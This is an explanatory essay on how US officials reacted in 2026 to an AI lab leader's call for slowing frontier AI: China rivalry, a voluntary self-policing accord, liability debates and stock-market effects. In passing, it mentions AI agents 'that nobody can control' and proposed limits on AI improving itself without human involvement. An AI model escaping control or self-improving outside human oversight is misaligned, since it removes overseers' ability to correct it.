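At his golf resort in Ireland on the Sunday, Trump blamed "negative forces" for bringing up dangers that he said would not happen, and argued that the United States had to keep its lead over China. On the Monday he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI and data centres. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports these remarks and also quotes Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, who opposed a moratorium. Johnson said that if Congress rushed to regulate "we will lose the race to China", and he wanted companies to take the lead on safety. Neither man mentioned share prices in these remarks.

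David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that he supported the companies slowing down if their unreleased models were frightening enough to justify it, but that they should "stop pretending" they needed anyone's permission. He suspected that their real worry was lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. In May he had compared stopping progress in AI to halting the American economy. If he had meant that literally, he should have tried to talk Amodei and Altman out of slowing down. His reply makes more sense if he objected mainly to government restrictions and had used the growth figures as an argument against them. He may also have doubted that the companies would slow down.

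Kevin Hassett was the most favourable. Anews' *White House economic adviser downplays market risks from AI safety warnings* (2026) reports that he called the essay a "very thoughtful letter" and supported placing independent observers inside AI companies, like supervisors in banks. He thought the greater danger was a hostile power or group obtaining better AI than the United States had for its defence.

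Scott Bessent told a House committee on 15 September that the government should not exempt AI developers from liability, because holding them responsible was the best guarantee of safety. He said they were asking for such an exemption in return for slowing down. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reports that Amodei's plan asked for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. A waiver that lets rivals talk to each other would probably concern competition law, so Bessent may have misunderstood the request. He may also have been thinking of an Illinois bill to limit developers' liability, which OpenAI had backed.

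Bessent became more dismissive in October. On 3 October he told Axios that alarm without solutions was not leadership (金融界, *美财长贝森特批评Anthropic、OpenAI等风险警告*, 2026), although Amodei had offered a three-step plan. Nearly three weeks later he turned to market risk and dismissed the idea that the AI boom posed a "systemic" danger (Ruberry, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*, 2026). A leaked draft from his own department had warned that a downturn in AI would hurt much of the financial system. If he had seen the draft, he either disagreed with it or thought it unwise to repeat its warning.

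The Global Times, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, also objected to the essay, calling it a "Cold War playbook". In a passage that Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newspaper accuses the United States of trying to hold back Chinese AI and keep China out of global rule-making. The editorial was not a government statement, and the two governments were discussing some of the same dangers. reporter.gr's *Μπέσεντ* describes talks on 20 September in which Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, considered a channel for reporting AI incidents, including agents that nobody can control. The Global Times suspected that a slowdown would protect America's lead, whereas Trump and Johnson feared that it would give that lead away. Rivalry between the two countries explains these opposite readings better than a stake in AI shares does.

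### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump hardened his refusal. At the launch of a government chatbot, he promised that he would "never stifle" AI, said he expected it to surpass the industrial revolution, and said the United States was leading by a lot, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Later that day he signed a voluntary accord with Amodei, Musk, Huang, the heads of Google and Meta, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

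Under the accord, each company promises to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them and have a committee of its board review the findings. The document leaves room to turn these steps into law later, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Musk compared it to companies "grading each other's homework", which he considered better than each grading its own, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026).

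The accord comes closest to the first of Amodei's steps, though an auditor who checks a company's controls may see less than an evaluator who works there every day. None of these promises limits how fast the companies improve their models. Trump also rejected part of the third step. The Business Times' *Trump reaffirms support for data centres after talks with AI executives* (2026) reports that he said he did not want to govern AI jointly with President Xi Jinping, because this would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese ones.

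The accord was politically useful five weeks before the midterm elections. In a poll reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 73 per cent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent said that slowing AI development would be good. Trump could tell these voters that he had acted, even though he had not asked any company to build less. He would have had reason to avoid binding rules whether he wanted to protect the AI boom, the lead over China or his donors. Some of his largest donors were AI executives and investors.

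In November, Amodei (2026) moved from appeals to proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wanted the law to require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and to set speed limits that would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. Anthropic had by then begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei still considered a full pause infeasible and undesirable. In a commentary from 2 December, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi argues that even the standards Anthropic sets for itself are "woefully inadequate" and that its example encourages others to race towards more powerful AI.

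### When officials did mention the market

Hassett discussed markets the day after Amodei's essay because his CNN interviewer asked whether the warnings would cause turmoil. He said he did not expect any. A reassuring forecast was the safe answer whatever he believed, but he also praised the essay in the interview, which an official worried mainly about share prices would have had little reason to do.

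Trump began with China, but by the end of the month the economy was also among his reasons. Within days of the essay, he described AI and data centres as the strongest engine of economic development in history, and on 29 September he praised the executives for a technology that would bring "unbelievable growth". The Los Angeles Times reported that he also worried privately about hysteria jolting the market. None of the officials who answered Amodei appears to have mentioned pensions, though Trump did later, when shares fell after the election.

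The clearest admission came two months later, when CNBC asked Trump whether the stock market had influenced his effort to get Nvidia's Jensen Huang reinstated. He replied, "Probably so, but the bigger impact was the long term", according to Romm, Ember and Smith in *Jensen Huang's return shows the lengths Trump will go*. Trump also wrote that the country needed Nvidia for its economy to prosper. On the day Huang returned, Nvidia's shares rose by more than 30 per cent and the S&P 500 by about 4.7 per cent.

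Even in this case, Trump had other motives. Business Standard's *Why Trump pushed to bring Jensen Huang back on top* (2026) adds that he feared a Chinese company would hire Huang and was loyal to an adviser who had donated to his White House ballroom. He also reported Nvidia holdings worth between $12.5 million and $58 million at the end of 2025, though the White House says outside institutions manage them without his involvement.

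Some of Trump's own party objected. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, said that the president had put profit over national security. When an interviewer put this accusation to Hassett on 29 November, he answered that Nvidia's success is itself a matter of national security because its chips keep the United States ahead, according to CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) of the programme. Officials who see AI companies' profits and the country's safety as the same thing may themselves be unable to tell which of the two they are protecting.

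### The price of the warning

If the call for a slowdown caused the S&P 500's entire fall on 14 September, it cost American households about $190 billion of their $40 trillion in shares. If they cut spending by 2 cents for each dollar lost, they would spend about $4 billion less, or roughly 0.01 per cent of GDP. The worked example of official silence assumed that a warning would destroy 2 per cent of the wealth at stake, so the official did better to speak only if the harm outside the markets exceeded 1.7 times that wealth. If a warning destroys only 0.48 per cent and the other numbers stay the same, that threshold falls to about a fifth of the wealth.

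A warning would do more economic harm in some countries than in others. South Korea's main share index fell that day along with SK Hynix, and the country has few companies like Alphabet that could gain from spending less on chips. South Korea's finance minister would therefore have more reason to fear a warning than the US Treasury secretary.

An official warning could also lower share prices more than Amodei's did. He cannot make his competitors slow down, and investors already knew that the president opposed the idea. If Amodei's essay raised investors' estimate of the chance of a lasting slowdown by 10 percentage points, and this caused the unexplained 4.9 per cent fall in chip shares, a lasting slowdown itself would lower those shares by about 49 per cent (4.9 ÷ 0.1). If the estimate rose by 30 points, the fall from a slowdown would be about 16 per cent. Nobody knows the true figure,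 but a president who endorsed the plan would have made a slowdown much more likely and would probably have caused a larger fall.

A stake in AI shares therefore gives officials a stronger reason to avoid binding limits than to avoid talking about danger. The administration's conduct fits this. Hassett praised the essay and Sacks told companies to slow down if they wished, but nobody in the White House proposed a limit on the pace of development. The same conduct is equally consistent with fear of China, because the country would also lose its lead by limiting American companies but not by giving a speech.

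Trump and Johnson first replied before American trading resumed on the Monday, so they were not responding to the fall in share prices, though they may have expected one. In November Trump readily admitted that the market had probably influenced him over Nvidia. He might have said the same about Amodei's proposal if a reporter had asked, but in his published answers from September he did not address whether the market had influenced him.
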